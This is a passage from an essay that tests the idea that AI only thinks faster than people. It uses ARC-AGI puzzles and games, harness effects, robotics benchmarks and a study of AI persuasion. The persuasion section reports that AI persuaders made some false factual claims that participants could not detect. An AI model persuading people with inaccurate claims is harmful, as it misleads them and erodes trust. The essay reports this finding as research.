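But a long horizon doesn't show that a system is better than people. People have completed most of the tasks, so even a system with an unlimited horizon might do nothing that a person couldn't. METR's human times also come from people who are new to the project, and someone familiar with it would usually be quicker. The growth in horizons is evidence that progress in programming hasn't slowed, but it is compatible with the speed-only thesis.

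### Puzzles that assume only core knowledge

François Chollet, who had argued in 2017 that all intelligence is specialised, introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with one rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For example, any area enclosed by a green line might turn yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, a basic understanding of objects, number, space and agents that children have very early in life. Evolution probably gave people much of this knowledge, and the puzzles contain no language, so a model's training on large amounts of text should help it less than usual.

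*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI systems scored below 20 per cent on the first version of the test until 2024. An average puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the organisation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests. These results count against the view that a model trained on human writing inherits the human mind, because the models were trained on far more text than any person reads but lacked abilities that most people use without effort.

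The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes each. It tested the puzzles on more than 400 people to make sure humans could solve every one, though the average person solved about 60 per cent. The best reasoning models scored about 4 per cent at launch. The winner of that year's competition, which limited the computing power entrants could use, scored 24 per cent. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent, costing about $14 per puzzle.

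Some of this progress may have come from practice on similar puzzles. The puzzle data represents each colour as a number, and the foundation's instructions to models don't explain the code. Yet while working on one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. A developer could also have a model generate new puzzles of the same kind, check its own solutions and train on millions of them. The score would then be a weaker measure of how well the model handles unfamiliar problems.

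### Games without instructions

To make such practice less useful, the foundation replaced the puzzles with games in ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what each action does and how to win. The designers avoided letters, numerals and familiar symbols, such as the image of a key, and kept most of the games private.

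The score depends on how many actions a player uses. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions to complete a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)^2 for that level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation used only games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that somebody completed each one, and an individual would usually do worse. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. The foundation wrote that reasoning models were still "bottlenecked by human intelligence", and expected them to do well only in subjects their training had covered.

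Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

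Memory mattered more than thinking time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its score with maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because people don't forget their reasoning after each move.

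People are still far cheaper than Astra at this task. Averaged over the test's 55 games, Astra's best runs cost about $340 per game with the Provider Adapter and about $475 with the Standard harness. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity, though the price of a model run includes much more than electricity.

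Astra's results are evidence against a ceiling at the level of an ordinary person, even for skills that rest on core knowledge. They don't show that it can do anything people can't, because the foundation had rejected every game that fewer than two people completed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that all versions of ARC are meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so models would do badly at first, as the early ones did, even if they were ahead of people at most other things.

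### How much experience a learner needs

A learner that finds the rules of a new game in fewer moves is learning from less experience. ARC Prize found that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to keep an advantage in this, even over an AI that completed the games. The score reflects little of Astra's lead, because using half as many actions as a person earns no more than using 13 per cent fewer.

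As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, only actions in the game affect the score, so a model can reason as long as it likes before each move. People had 20 to 30 minutes per game, and the $5 bonus rewarded them for finishing, not for using few moves. Someone with a whole day and a reason to be careful might use far fewer actions. Astra's advantage may therefore come partly from fast thinking, although its high score with no reasoning effort suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

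Models need far more experience before they reach this point. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. A model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens gets about ten thousand times as much. The knowledge a child inherits through evolution seems too small to make up the difference, because the human genome contains less than 800 megabytes of information and the model's training text comes to several terabytes. People therefore seem to learn language from much less data than models do, although Astra learns a small new game in fewer moves than people do.

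People may still do better at more complicated games. The ARC games have fixed rules and a clear way to win, and most take a successful person only a few minutes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in July of whether models improve with practice at a complex board game, and reported that they struggled to learn from experience. Astra came out two months later, so that result may be out of date.

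### Moravec's observation and robots

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine the parts of the brain that animals use to see and move. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so we find it hard and machines can match us at it more easily.

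Perception may also have held models back in ARC-AGI-3. A person sees shapes on the screen immediately, whereas a model may receive 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning in these games. *ARC-AGI-3* disagrees, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game when researchers gave it a specially designed harness, even though the grid format stayed the same. But on another game it scored zero with or without the harness. The harness also let the model run programs on its record of the game, which may have made up for weak perception.

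Robotics tests Moravec's observation more directly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics benchmark that runs in simulation. The three other models with reported scores got between 27.6 and 39.4 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the gap fits the pattern Moravec described. A simulation also leaves out much of what makes physical work difficult, such as worn parts and objects that slip or bend unexpectedly.

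This gap doesn't support the speed-only thesis, which says that AI inherits human limits, because here models seem to lack a human strength. People balance and judge how hard to grip a cup without being able to explain how, so human writing contains very little about these skills and a language model can learn little about them from its training text. The remedy would be different data, such as recordings of movement or practice in simulation, and the jump to 64.9 per cent suggests that models can improve.

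The uneven results count against the idea that these models are just fast people. A person whose thinking sped up a thousand times could still tie a shoelace. Models that can solve open problems in mathematics but have trouble with simulated robots have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from ours.

### Persuasion at human speed

People have probably needed to persuade one another for as long as they have had language. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for making and judging arguments. If so, evolution should have made people hard to beat at persuasion too.

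*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. Nobody told the participants which they were talking to. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

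The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points more than the control conversations did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. The AI models also beat the winners of a persuasion tournament among ordinary people by 5.6 points, and people recruited at random by 8.2 points. In a later experiment, AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

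To find out why, the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the AI had to wait about 92 seconds and keep its replies to about 55 words, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

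Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from making more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well. Some of the AI's claims were false, and participants were largely unable to tell which.

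The coaching results also suggest that the AI's advantage was speed. Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of training, in which they could argue with the AI, review their old conversations and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Go professionals, however, improved markedly after studying programs that beat them. People can learn a program's better ideas, but coaching can't enable a debater to write 294 words in a second.

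The AI also raised more money for charity. In the fourth experiment, people talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The experiment didn't include a slowed AI, so it doesn't show whether speed explains the AI's much larger advantage here.

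Most of the effects faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

The result with the slowed AI gives the speed-only thesis its most direct support in this section, because the AI's lead disappeared when the researchers removed its speed. The result also fits a ceiling near the level of the best human persuaders. But the researchers changed the length of the replies and the delay together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They also instructed the AI to persuade by giving information, which suits long messages, and another approach might have worked better in 55 words. Hackenburg and colleagues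 could give human debaters an hour to write each reply, to see whether 300 words full of facts would persuade people as well as the AI did.
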